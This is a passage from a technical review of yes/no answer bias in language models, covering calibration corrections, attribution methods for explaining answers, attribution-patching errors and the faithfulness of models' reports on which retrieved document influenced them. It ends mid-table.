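In three of the four models, the bias toward "no" was strongest where knowledge was missing. Song and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which a model answers "no" when it cannot work out the answer. Mistral is the exception. Size alone does not explain the difference, since GPT-4o is far larger than Mistral but more biased.

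When knowledge is missing, the bias towards "no" depends heavily on having to produce a bare "no". When models instead chose between "X wrote the novel" and "X did not write the novel", they showed no consistent lean, and on average Llama and GPT-4o leaned slightly towards affirming. This difference is hard to explain if "no" is just a sensible bet. Most names proposed as the author of an obscure novel are wrong, so a person who has never heard of the novel would do well to reject the proposal, but the same reasoning should also favour "X did not write the novel".

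The opposite lean in the statement form also inflates the score somewhat. It accounts for about a fifth of Llama's 0.40, so that figure doesn't measure only what happens with "yes" and "no". Song and colleagues also tried a third form, which ended the question with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". This reduced the lean in most cases for every model except Mistral. Huang found a similar result for Sonnet 4.5 by separating word, position and verdict.

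### What context, "I don't know" and written reasoning changed

Questions that a model lacks knowledge for may differ from the others in other ways, such as being longer or more obscure. Supplying the missing facts is a better test because the questions stay the same. Song and colleagues added a passage with the necessary information to the questions each model had lacked knowledge for. In the yes/no form, Llama's Δ fell from 0.64 to 0.17, GPT-4o's from 0.27 to 0.15, and Qwen's from 0.83 to 0.41, which is still a large imbalance. Mistral's hardly changed. Missing knowledge is therefore a cause of the imbalance in three of these models, but not the only one.

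An "I don't know" option adds no information, but it gives the model an alternative to "yes" or "no" when it is uncertain. Most of the answers that changed to this option had been "no". On questions where Qwen lacked knowledge, 94% of its "no" answers became "Unanswerable", compared with 30% of its "yes" answers when "yes" was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For GPT-4o, the shares were 55–62% of "no" answers and 34–44% of "yes" answers.

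With the option, models also withdraw correct answers. Where Qwen's knowledge was correct, it withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers but only 9% of its correct "yes" answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 7% and 3%, respectively. A lower bias score can therefore partly reflect the loss of correct "no" answers.

Song and colleagues found that chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, usually raised the negative bias score, even though it might be expected to help by drawing out relevant knowledge. In one example, GPT-4o was asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. It correctly answered "yes" when it replied directly. When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, then wrote that there was no widely available information that he had attended the university, and got the answer wrong. It treated a lack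 of evidence for the claim as evidence against it. Written reasoning may strengthen the bias this way in general, but a single example can't establish that.

The average effect is also less uniform than the bias score suggests. These are the figures for missing knowledge without a supporting passage:

| Model | Δ, yes/no form: direct → with reasoning | Negative bias score: direct → with reasoning |
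|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 → 0.33 | −0.04 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

Reasoning made Mistral and GPT-4o lean further towards "no". Qwen's yes/no answers became slightly more balanced, and its score rose only because its choices between statements became much more balanced. All four models are older than the ones Huang tested, several of which became less biased when they reasoned at length. Song and colleagues' result shows that prompting for reasoning does not reliably remove the bias, but it does not show that reasoning amplifies the bias in general.

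### Whether attention explains the answer

All of this could be true even if attention to the word "No" were not the cause. Attention weights show where a head gets information, but other weights determine what it does with that information. *How Language Models Process Negation* cites earlier work that found heads that lower the score of the word they attend to. A head with a high negative attention score could therefore make "no" less likely.

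Song and colleagues also measured attention to the answer words, this time dividing the score by the number of tokens. In one of the two open models with a strong lean, the score was slightly lower when knowledge was missing (5.71) than when it was correct (5.88), although the model answered "no" far more readily when knowledge was missing. In the other model, the score was higher when knowledge was missing (0.98) than when it was correct (0.69). Attention to the answer words therefore does not explain the effect of missing knowledge in both models.

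The retraining experiment is better evidence than a correlation because changing the heads changed the answers. Yu and colleagues also found that tuning randomly chosen heads generally gave worse results, so the attention score did help select useful ones. But the training rewarded the answer "yes", and tuning any weights that could affect the output might have made that answer more frequent. In some variants of the experiment, F1 was higher even though the attention score had risen. The score is a reasonable way to find heads worth testing, but it doesn't explain why a model answered "no" to a particular question.

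An attention pattern can also seem to explain a model's errors if nobody has checked how often it occurs when the model is right. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied a related problem, in which a model uses a word that its instructions forbid. Qwen2.5-7B received 2,500 prompts, such as one that asked for the capital of France in a single word but told it not to use "Paris". It failed on 624 of them. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures, but also in 92.6% of the successes. The first version of the paper did not report the rate for successes, which Rana added in a revision that corrected several errors.

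Comparing the word's probability with and without the instruction was more informative. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana also took activations from a run without the instruction and substituted them into the run with it, at the position where the answer begins. In the successes, substituting them at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, so the original activations contained the suppression. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. Much of the difference between failures and successes came from feed-forward networks, the components of a layer that process each position separately.

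Rana's result gives reason for caution about using attention as evidence, but it does not refute the claims about negative heads. The study covers one model and a different task, and it averages attention over all the heads in a layer, which could hide a few influential ones.

Switching attention off tests more directly whether it matters. *How Language Models Process Negation* used 648 pairs of sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". Six open models preferred the correct ending in 92–97% of the sentences without the negation, but in only 45–58% of those with it. Yet adding the negation nearly always moved the scores in the right direction, so the models were processing "not" but something else was outweighing it.

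To find out what, the researchers blocked attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, the last position could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no information about the sentence, while the rest of the calculation ran as usual. This raised accuracy on the negated sentences in all six models:

| Model | Unchanged | Later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
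| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The intervention changed nothing else and involved no training, so it shows that attention in those layers was causing some of the errors. About a third of the answers were still wrong, however, and even these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best starting layer for each model. Blocking attention around layer 17 made Llama-3.1-8B better at negation, but blocking it around layer 14 made the model worse.

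The models made these errors while completing sentences, by following familiar associations as if "not" were absent. A lean towards "no" is a different problem, but the same method could apply to it. If the heads that Yu and colleagues selected cause unwarranted "no" answers, blocking those heads without retraining should make such answers less frequent while leaving the correct ones mostly intact.

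### How general the leaning is

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families on about 6,600 yes/no questions, half of which had the correct answer "yes". With two worked examples in the prompt, all the models leaned moderately towards "no". Many of the questions were easy, such as whether 2 plus 4 equals 6, and some contained their own answer. In one type, the model reads that Julie travelled to the park and must then say whether she is in the bedroom. Missing facts can't explain why the base Llama3.1-8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time on the set that includes this type.

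Their results also complicate the idea that chatbot training causes the bias, because models fine-tuned to follow instructions were usually less biased than their base models. On the same set, the fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B gave its more frequent answer about 63% of the time. Cheung and colleagues had found the reverse when they tested models from the same family on moral dilemmas. The two findings can both be true if fine-tuning makes a model better at simple factual questions and more reluctant to endorse actions.

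The direction of the lean also varies. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short inferences involving words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "the guest must be at the party" implies that the guest is probably there, but "the guest might be at the party" does not. The prompts contained all the necessary premises, and the researchers switched off written reasoning wherever they could.

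The study measured bias as accuracy when "yes" was correct minus accuracy when "no" was correct, so a positive value means a lean towards "yes", the opposite of Song and colleagues' Δ. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family. Bias was +0.84 in the smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 in the version with 4 billion, +0.28 with 8 billion and −0.39 with 14 billion.

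Overall accuracy can hide a bias of this size, so Hasan and colleagues also reported each model's accuracy on "yes" questions or on "no" questions, whichever was lower. They call this the competence floor. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to 80 questions on a test and "no" to the other 20. A model that always says "yes" gets 80% overall but has a floor of 0. A model that gets 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 right scores only 70% overall but has a floor of 0.70. Answering by coin flip would give a floor of about 0.5, and only nine of the 29 models did better. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 55% overall with a floor of 0.10.

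However, the floor may understate the strongest models' competence. Half the main questions were negated, as in "Is it false that the guest will probably be there?" When the premise is only that the guest might be there, the benchmark counts "yes" as correct. But a claim isn't false just because the premise doesn't establish it, so "no" is a defensible answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the benchmark's answer to just 25% of these negated questions about invalid inferences, which accounts for most of its apparent bias of −0.25. On the questions without negation, it was right 89% of the time when "yes" was correct and 87% when "no" was, so it had almost no bias. The smaller models were still biased on these questions. The smallest Qwen3 was right 99.7% of the time when "yes" was correct and 3% when "no" was, while the smallest Gemma 4 scored 45% and 99%.

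### Correcting the answer prior

If a lean is roughly constant across questions, one can estimate it and subtract it without knowing its cause. Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, uses a small calibration set of questions with known answers, half of them "yes" and half "no". It averages the logarithm of the probability of each answer word over this set, then subtracts those averages from the corresponding values for every new question. In terms of log-odds, this amounts to

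corrected log-odds = log-odds − average log-odds on the calibration set

In the earlier example, the facts contributed 1.0 towards "yes" and the form of the prompt 1.5 towards "no", giving log-odds of −0.5. Suppose the facts contribute 1.0 towards the correct answer in every calibration question. In a balanced set these contributions cancel, leaving average log-odds of −1.5. Subtracting −1.5 from −0.5 gives 1.0, so the answer changes to "yes".

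The balance of "yes" and "no" among the correct answers to the calibration questions matters. If four-fifths were "yes", the facts would contribute 0.6 on average and the average log-odds would be −0.9. The method would then treat some of the evidence for "yes" as bias, and the corrected value would be only 0.4.

Earlier methods don't need known answers. Contextual calibration estimates the lean by putting an empty input such as "N/A" where the question should be. Batch calibration averages over the questions being tested, whatever their answers. On the set with the question about Julie, the basic Llama3.1-8B was 59% accurate. Contextual calibration raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, batch calibration by 27 and RBCorr by 29. RBCorr was not always the best of the three, and it made little difference when the bias was already small. On questions about the properties of objects, the fine-tuned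 version's accuracy stayed at 86%.

A large gain like the one from 59% to 88% shows that the model's scores already distinguished "yes" questions from "no" questions, but that the cut-off between the two answers was in the wrong place. If the scores are the same for true and false proposals, moving the cut-off only trades one kind of error for another, much as the retrained heads did on GSM8K.

A correction also has to be estimated for the setting where it will be used. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated in one setting to another, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Transfers between question sets succeeded in 22% of cases, and those between models or between prompt formats in 10%. The bias therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and kind of question, and a developer who changes any of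 these has to estimate it again. Estimating it also requires the probabilities of the answer words, which providers of closed models do not always give.

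## Marking the words that decided an answer

Correcting a lean can make a model's answers more accurate overall, but it does not explain any individual answer. When a question comes with a passage of text, an obvious way to explain the answer is to highlight the words that produced it. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its influence on the answer. The highest-scoring words form a rationale, the text offered as the reason for the answer. The usual way to test whether a rationale is faithful is to delete it, but critics have questioned whether this test is fair.

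### BoolQ and ERASER

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected about 16,000 yes/no questions from people who wanted to know the answers. Most came from Google searches that began with words such as "is", "did" or "can" and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator found a passage on the page that answered the question and recorded "yes" or "no". The passages average 108 tokens.

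Spotting a paraphrase is enough to answer fewer than 40% of the questions. In nearly 7%, the answer depends on what the passage leaves out. For example, one question asks whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage mentions that the daughter competed at the 2018 Olympic trials. A reader can infer "no" because the passage would surely have mentioned her qualifying, but no highlighted word could express that reason.

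"Yes" is correct for 62% of the questions, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 62%. Clark and colleagues' best model scored 80.4%. It was a version of BERT, an early transformer trained to classify text. Current models are far larger and more capable, so that score is now only of historical interest. Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because some of the recorded answers are wrong. When three of the researchers rechecked 110 questions, they disagreed with the annotators on 11, judging six of those answers debatable and five plain mistakes.

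*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines BoolQ with six other datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. Its version of BoolQ has 6,363 questions for training, 1,491 for validation and 2,817 for testing. Each question comes with a whole Wikipedia article, about 3,600 tokens on average, instead of a single passage. The original articles were no longer available, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the closest match to each passage.

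For most BoolQ questions, the human rationale is that recovered passage. Three paid annotators marked all the evidence in 199 of the test articles, and they agreed only moderately. An annotator's marks matched the majority's with an average F1 score of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical marks.

### Four ways to score the words

One BoolQ question asks whether it is legal to break out of prison in Germany. The passage lists Germany among the countries whose law treats the wish to escape as human nature. It adds that escapees who break no other laws "are not charged for anything" and that "no extra time is added to their sentence". The recorded answer is "yes".

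Either "not charged" or "no extra time" alone would support the answer "yes". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 with the full passage, 0.80 without "not charged", 0.88 without "no extra time" and 0.40 without both. Attribution methods normally score single words or tokens, but this example treats each phrase as one unit to simplify the arithmetic.

**Leave-one-out**, also called occlusion, removes one unit at a time and records the fall in probability. "Not charged" scores 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and "no extra time" scores 0.02. The method assumes that nothing else in the text can substitute for the deleted words. Here the two phrases can substitute for each other, so both scores are low, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.50.

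**LIME** makes many copies of the passage with random words missing, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula adds a fixed amount for each word present to a constant. Suppose the full passage has a weight of 4, the copies with one phrase have a weight of 2 and the copy without either phrase has a weight of 1. The best fit then gives "not charged" 0.23 and "no extra time" 0.15. LIME assumes that the effects of words add up, at least near the original text. In this example they don't, and the formula predicts 0.57 for the copy without either phrase, while the model gives 0.40.

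**Shapley values**, from game theory, divide the total change among the units. The method adds the phrases back one at a time, in each possible order. Adding "not charged" first raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.88, a gain of 0.48, but adding it second gains only 0.10. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.21 for "no extra time", and the two values add up to the full 0.50.

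This assumes that the model's output is meaningful for every combination of missing words. The number of combinations also doubles with each added unit. A passage of 108 tokens has about 3 × 10³² of them, so practical versions use a sample or an approximation.

**Integrated gradients** fades the words in gradually instead of deleting them. The method starts from a blank input and moves in a straight line towards the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the actual tokens. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, use all zeros as the blank. At each step the method computes the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each number changed slightly. A token's score is

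score = (embedding − blank) · average gradient along the path

To see why the average matters, let a and b run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present), and suppose the probability of "yes" is

0.40 + 0.48a + 0.40b − 0.38ab

This reproduces all four probabilities above. The gradient for "not charged" is 0.48 − 0.38b, which falls from 0.48 at the start of the path to 0.10 at the end. A method that used only the gradient at the full passage would score the phrase 0.10, the same as leave-one-out. The average along the path is 0.29, which matches the Shapley value in this simple case but may not in a real network. Averaging along the path assumes that the blank carries no information and that half-faded words, which correspond to no actual text, still produce meaningful outputs.

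| Method | "not charged" | "no extra time" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| LIME (with the weights above) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Shapley values | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients (with the formula above) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

All four methods rank "not charged" higher, but a reader who saw only the leave-one-out scores might conclude that the model had barely used either phrase. The methods also require different access to the model. According to a survey by Madsen and colleagues, SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, only requires running the model, while integrated gradients also requires the model's gradients, which users of closed models usually can't get.

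### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To test whether a rationale is faithful, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures, both based on the probability of the answer that the model originally gave:

comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(rationale alone)

If both phrases together are the rationale for the German prison answer, the probability of "yes" is 0.90 with the full passage and 0.40 without the rationale. If the probability is 0.85 with only the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the probability should stay nearly the same when only the rationale remains. If the rationale were "no extra time" alone, its comprehensiveness would be just 0.02, so this measure, like leave-one-out, can miss evidence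 that the text repeats elsewhere.

A rationale that covers the whole text has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so only rationales of similar length can be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, average the results, and compare them with scores for randomly chosen words.

Both measures are based on probabilities, so they can hide an effect when a model is very confident. In the example, deleting the rationale lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2.6. The same fall from log-odds of 6.0 would give a comprehensiveness of only 0.03.

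### How the methods perform

Most tests of attribution methods use tasks other than yes/no questions. ERASER's results for BoolQ are an exception:

| Method | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Gradient | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Attention weights matched the human marks far better than the other two methods did, so a reader would find the words with the highest weights the most convincing. But deleting those words had the least effect on the answer.

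But these differences are tiny, and the model was poor. The articles were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network. Its F1, averaged across the two answers, was 0.47, while always answering "yes" would give about 0.38. If the article hardly affected the model's answers, no choice of words could score well on comprehensiveness. On film reviews, where the model's F1 was 0.97, LIME scored 0.187 and random words scored 0.058.

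*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) added two tests that do not delete anything. Sensitivity is the smallest amount of noise in the embeddings of the top-ranked words that changes the model's answer, so a lower value suggests that the method found words that matter. Stability is the correlation between the method's rankings for the original text and for a version with some words replaced by synonyms. The researchers search for the synonyms that disturb the ranking most without much changing the model's score.

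They used 200 texts from each of three sets, with two possible labels per text but no yes/no questions. Two sets were reviews, positive or negative, and the third was news articles about world affairs or business. These are the results for BERT on one set of reviews, from Yelp:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
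| LIME | 0.511 | 1.260 | 0.002 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.480 | 1.135 | 0.662 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.417 | 1.350 | 0.793 |
| Gradient | 0.273 | 1.034 | 0.798 |
| Yin and colleagues' own method | 0.285 | 1.022 | 0.832 |
| Random | 0.166 | 1.641 | −0.254 |

LIME did best on comprehensiveness, but its ranking of the words after some were swapped for synonyms was essentially unrelated to its ranking before. Part of this may come from LIME's random sampling, which can change the scores even when the text stays the same. Yin and colleagues' method came first on both new tests, but it finds influential words with the same kind of search used to measure sensitivity, which gave it an advantage on that test. They acknowledge that low stability may come from the model and not the method. If swapping synonyms makes the model rely on different words, a faithful ranking should change too.

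### Human marks and language models

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on chat models, comparing attribution methods with asking the model which words mattered. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI), whether evidence supports or refutes a claim (FEVER), and which medical occupation a biography describes. The FEVER task is close to a yes/no question, but the models answered with labels other than yes and no.

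For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the test initially failed on e-SNLI and FEVER. Masking every word of the input changed fewer than 2% of their answers, because the models' answer prior was so strong that they gave one label almost regardless of the text. If a model would answer "entailment" whatever the sentences were, any rationale that points to words in those sentences is unfaithful, however sensible it looks.

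Fayyaz and colleagues then reduced the bias by fine-tuning the models on the tasks. The results below are for Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI after fine-tuning. "Input × gradient" multiplies each token's embedding by its gradient.

| Words masked | Agreement with human marks (F1, out of 100) | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Words the model named when asked | 30 | 22% |
| Highest attention weights | 29 | 30% |
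| Highest input × gradient | 49 | 46% |
| Random words | 27 | 28% |
| Words people marked | 100 | 51% |
| Every word | – | 81% |

Masking the words the model itself named changed fewer answers than masking random words. The comparison is somewhat biased against the model because it sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, so less was masked. Still, the model's account of its answers was a poor guide to what had influenced them.

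In this case, the method that agreed best with people was also the most faithful. On the biographies, the words that Llama-3 named agreed better with human marks than those chosen by input × gradient (60 against 47), but they were slightly less faithful, since masking them changed 16% of answers instead of 19%. With only about a hundred biographies, that is a difference of around three answers.

### Soft deletion

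Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every word in the rationale alike, and they keep or remove each word whole. Soft versions of these measures use every word's score. To measure comprehensiveness, they blank out a random part of each word's embedding in proportion to its score, so a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers. To measure sufficiency, they keep more of the embedding for words with higher scores.

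Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used these soft measures to compare ten attribution methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed texts, for example by naming the sport that LeBron James plays, and did not answer yes/no questions. Each score is the logarithm of a method's result divided by the result for random scores, so zero means no better than chance. These are averages over the six models:

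| Method | Completing a known fact | Completing a related word after a distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 3.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in ERASER's BoolQ results and in the Yelp test, both of which used hard deletion. Here, with soft deletion, it came last of these four methods on both tasks. The tasks and models also differed, so soft deletion may not be the reason. Noiser, the researchers' own method, finds important words by adding noise to embeddings, and soft deletion tests those words by damaging embeddings. Noiser's lead may reflect this similarity as well as greater faithfulness.

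### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion tests is that they feed the model text unlike anything in its training. If deleting both phrases from the German passage lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.40, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence left behind. Deleting a single word can be worse. Without "not", the passage suggests that escapees are charged, so the test measures the model's response to a false statement rather than to missing information. Fayyaz and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such tests measure faithfulness.

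The random rows in the tables serve as a comparison because deleting random words also breaks sentences. But deleting the words chosen by an attribution method may do more damage, which could explain some of the extra fall in probability. Random choices include many words like "the", whose loss may have little effect on a model, while attribution methods tend to pick nouns, verbs and negations.

Another reply is to retrain the model on texts with words deleted, so that gaps become familiar. DeYoung and colleagues mention a computer vision test that does this, retraining the model for each fraction of the input removed. But such a test measures the retrained models instead of the original. A retrained model may learn to rely on clues that the original ignored, and its answer would then survive a deletion that would have changed the original's.

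Developers can also build a model in which one part selects sentences as a rationale and another part answers from those sentences alone, as in one design that ERASER includes. DeYoung and colleagues consider these rationales faithful by construction. The answering part does depend only on the selected sentences, but this does not explain why the first part selected them. The best such model also had an average F1 of only 0.54 on BoolQ, and its selections matched few of the words in the human rationales.

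Yin and colleagues address this problem by adding a little noise to a word's embedding instead of deleting the word. They tested this on a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Its output stayed about 95% similar when they added noise to important words, but only about 80% similar when they deleted those words. An embedding with added noise still matches no real word, though, so their method only reduces the problem.

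Adding noise to a word also measures something slightly different from deleting it. If a model has classified a review as positive, deleting the word "hate" may change nothing, since the word did not support that answer, but changing the word slightly could still reverse the answer. Sensitivity to noise therefore picks out words that could have overturned the answer as well as words that supported it, and a user who wants to know why the model said "yes" may only want the supporting words.

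Replacing a word with a natural alternative avoids most of these problems. Changing "Germany" to another country leaves an ordinary sentence and shows whether the model used the country at all. But someone has to choose each replacement, and the result applies only to the fact they changed.

### Fast estimates of what components do

Researchers face a similar problem when they look for the attention heads or other components behind an answer. They can replace a component's activations with those from another prompt, as Rana did, which is called activation patching. Testing every component this way takes a long time in a large model. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of each replacement by computing the gradient of the output with respect to all the components' activations at once and multiplying it by the planned change in activations. The estimate is exact only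 if the output changes linearly with the activations.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error in this shortcut. If δ is the change in a component's activations, the true effect is

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the activations change, so the second term corrects for curvature.

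The formula from the German example shows how much this can matter. Let a and b now be two numbers in one component's activations, both currently 1, and suppose a patch sets both to 0. The gradients are 0.10 and 0.02, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.12. The second term adds a fall of 0.38, bringing the total to 0.50, the true effect. In a real model, the correction is not exact because it leaves a remainder.

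Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the second term to the first as a warning sign. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and here it is 0.38/0.12, or about 3.2. They propose running attribution patching on every component and correcting only those with a high ratio. The correction needs just one more backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. For large changes, they divide δ into smaller steps and correct each step.

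Earlier corrections were based on curvature within the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that mattered, because most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded.

They tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. In the names task, the model completes a sentence with one of two names.

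| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well for names in GPT-2 and Llama but hardly helped with facts in Gemma. In Pythia, the one-step version more than doubled the error, because the change in activations was too large for a single step. At the recommended threshold of 0.3, the warning sign caught 89% of the Pythia components whose estimates were off by more than half, but about two-thirds of the components it flagged were false alarms.

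The same errors could affect a search for heads that push a model towards "no", although none of the tasks involved yes/no questions. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect in the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. Researchers often directly test only the components that attribution patching ranks highly, so they might never test a head that it ranks too low.

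## Supplied documents: what changed the answer and what the model says changed it

Removal tests are more reliable with documents than with single words, because deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, while deleting one document out of nine leaves ordinary text. They also have a practical use. Many AI systems search the web or a company's files, add what they find to the prompt and have a model answer from it, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation. A user who gets a "yes" may want to know which document was responsible. The model will name one if asked, but running it again without that document may show that the answer barely depended on it.

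### Disputed questions with evidence on both sides

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) made this comparison with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power is considered renewable. GPT-4o wrote the questions. A program turned each one into a statement and its negation and searched Google for both. Other models labelled each page as supporting "yes", supporting "no" or neutral. Naphade dropped the neutral pages and any question without a page on each side, and kept the most relevant paragraph from each remaining page. This left 15,058 paragraphs, about nine per question, with almost equal numbers for "yes" and "no". The labelling models rated three-quarters of the paragraphs as weak evidence.

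Four models answered without the documents and then with all of them:

| Model | Average P(yes), no documents | Average P(yes), all documents | Answers that changed | Agreement with most documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.551 | 0.629 | 17.1% | 73% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 0.640 | 0.641 | 21.5% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.681 | 0.688 | 12.1% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.671 | 10.4% | 70% |

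The averages understate how much the answers changed. Gemini's average rose by only 0.001, yet about a fifth of its answers changed, so shifts towards "yes" and towards "no" must have largely cancelled out. The last column is also hard to interpret because Naphade doesn't report how often the models agreed with the majority before they saw any documents.

Naphade concludes that larger models' answers are harder to change, but the size of this effect is unclear. Naphade measures plasticity, the average change in the probability of "yes" regardless of direction, and reports 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B. That seems too small for a model that changed 12% of its answers. It almost exactly matches the change in the model's average probability of "yes", so it may be a net change in which increases and decreases cancel. A curve that Naphade fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models falls from 0.18 at 1 billion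 parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion, a much smaller decline than 0.0074 would imply.

### Repetition, order and conflict

Naphade tested four models on 200 questions, supplying only documents that opposed the model's initial answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. Paraphrases reversed more answers in all four models. For Llama, the rates were 69.8% with paraphrases and 62.9% with distinct documents, and for Gemini they were 75.6% and 63.7%. Distinct documents reversed more of Llama's answers when there were one or two documents, but paraphrases reversed more as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as more truthful.

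Two other explanations are possible. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its prose may be clearer than a paragraph scraped from a website. The questions also have only four or five documents per side on average, while the experiment allowed up to ten. If some questions ran out of distinct documents, the paraphrases had more chances to reverse the answer. Paraphrasing the distinct documents too, and using the same number of each, would settle both points.

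Repetition mattered less, and the models changed their answers less often, once the prompt contained one document on each side. In this setting, distinct documents had more effect than paraphrases in Llama, but not consistently in the smaller models. Order had a small effect. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first.

The models detected a conflict about 90% of the time and assigned documents to the correct side about 76% of the time. So when a model names the wrong document as the most influential, it has not necessarily misread the documents.

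### Asking the model which document mattered

For the self-report test, Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for each of 200 questions, in shuffled order, and asked which one would be "most impactful if removed". The reference answer came from leave-one-out, applied here to whole documents:

change for document j = | P(yes, all documents) − P(yes, all except j) |

The document with the largest change counts as the most influential, and a self-report counts as faithful only if it names that document. Llama's self-reports named it on 52 of the 200 questions (26%).

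With the dataset's average of 9.21 documents per question, a random pick would be right about 11% of the time, or on 22 of the 200 questions. The true chance level is somewhat higher because questions with few documents are easier to guess. If half the questions had 4 documents and half had 14, for example, chance would be 16%, or 32 questions. Llama's 52 matches are well above either figure. Its self-reports therefore contain some information about which document influenced the answer, but a user who relied on them would be wrong about three times out of four.

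Even the matches may not reflect self-knowledge. If Llama tends to name the document it read first, and early documents tend to have more influence, it will sometimes name the right document by coincidence. Naphade reports no comparison between Llama's answers and a rule of always choosing the first document, or between Llama's answers and another model's guesses about Llama.

The reference answers may be noisy too. Naphade describes reading the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens, but the published prompt has the model write out two probabilities that sum to 1. Written probabilities are often round numbers such as 0.7. If Llama wrote the same number after several different removals, those documents would have the same measured influence, and choosing one as the "most influential" would be arbitrary.

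In an invented example of the procedure, a town council asks a model whether a new bus lane has shortened journeys. Document A contains the bus company's timings, which show shorter journeys. Document B is a newspaper article that reports the same timings. Document C is a survey in which passengers complain of delays. With all three, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70.

| Document removed | P(yes) | Size of change |
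|---|---|---|
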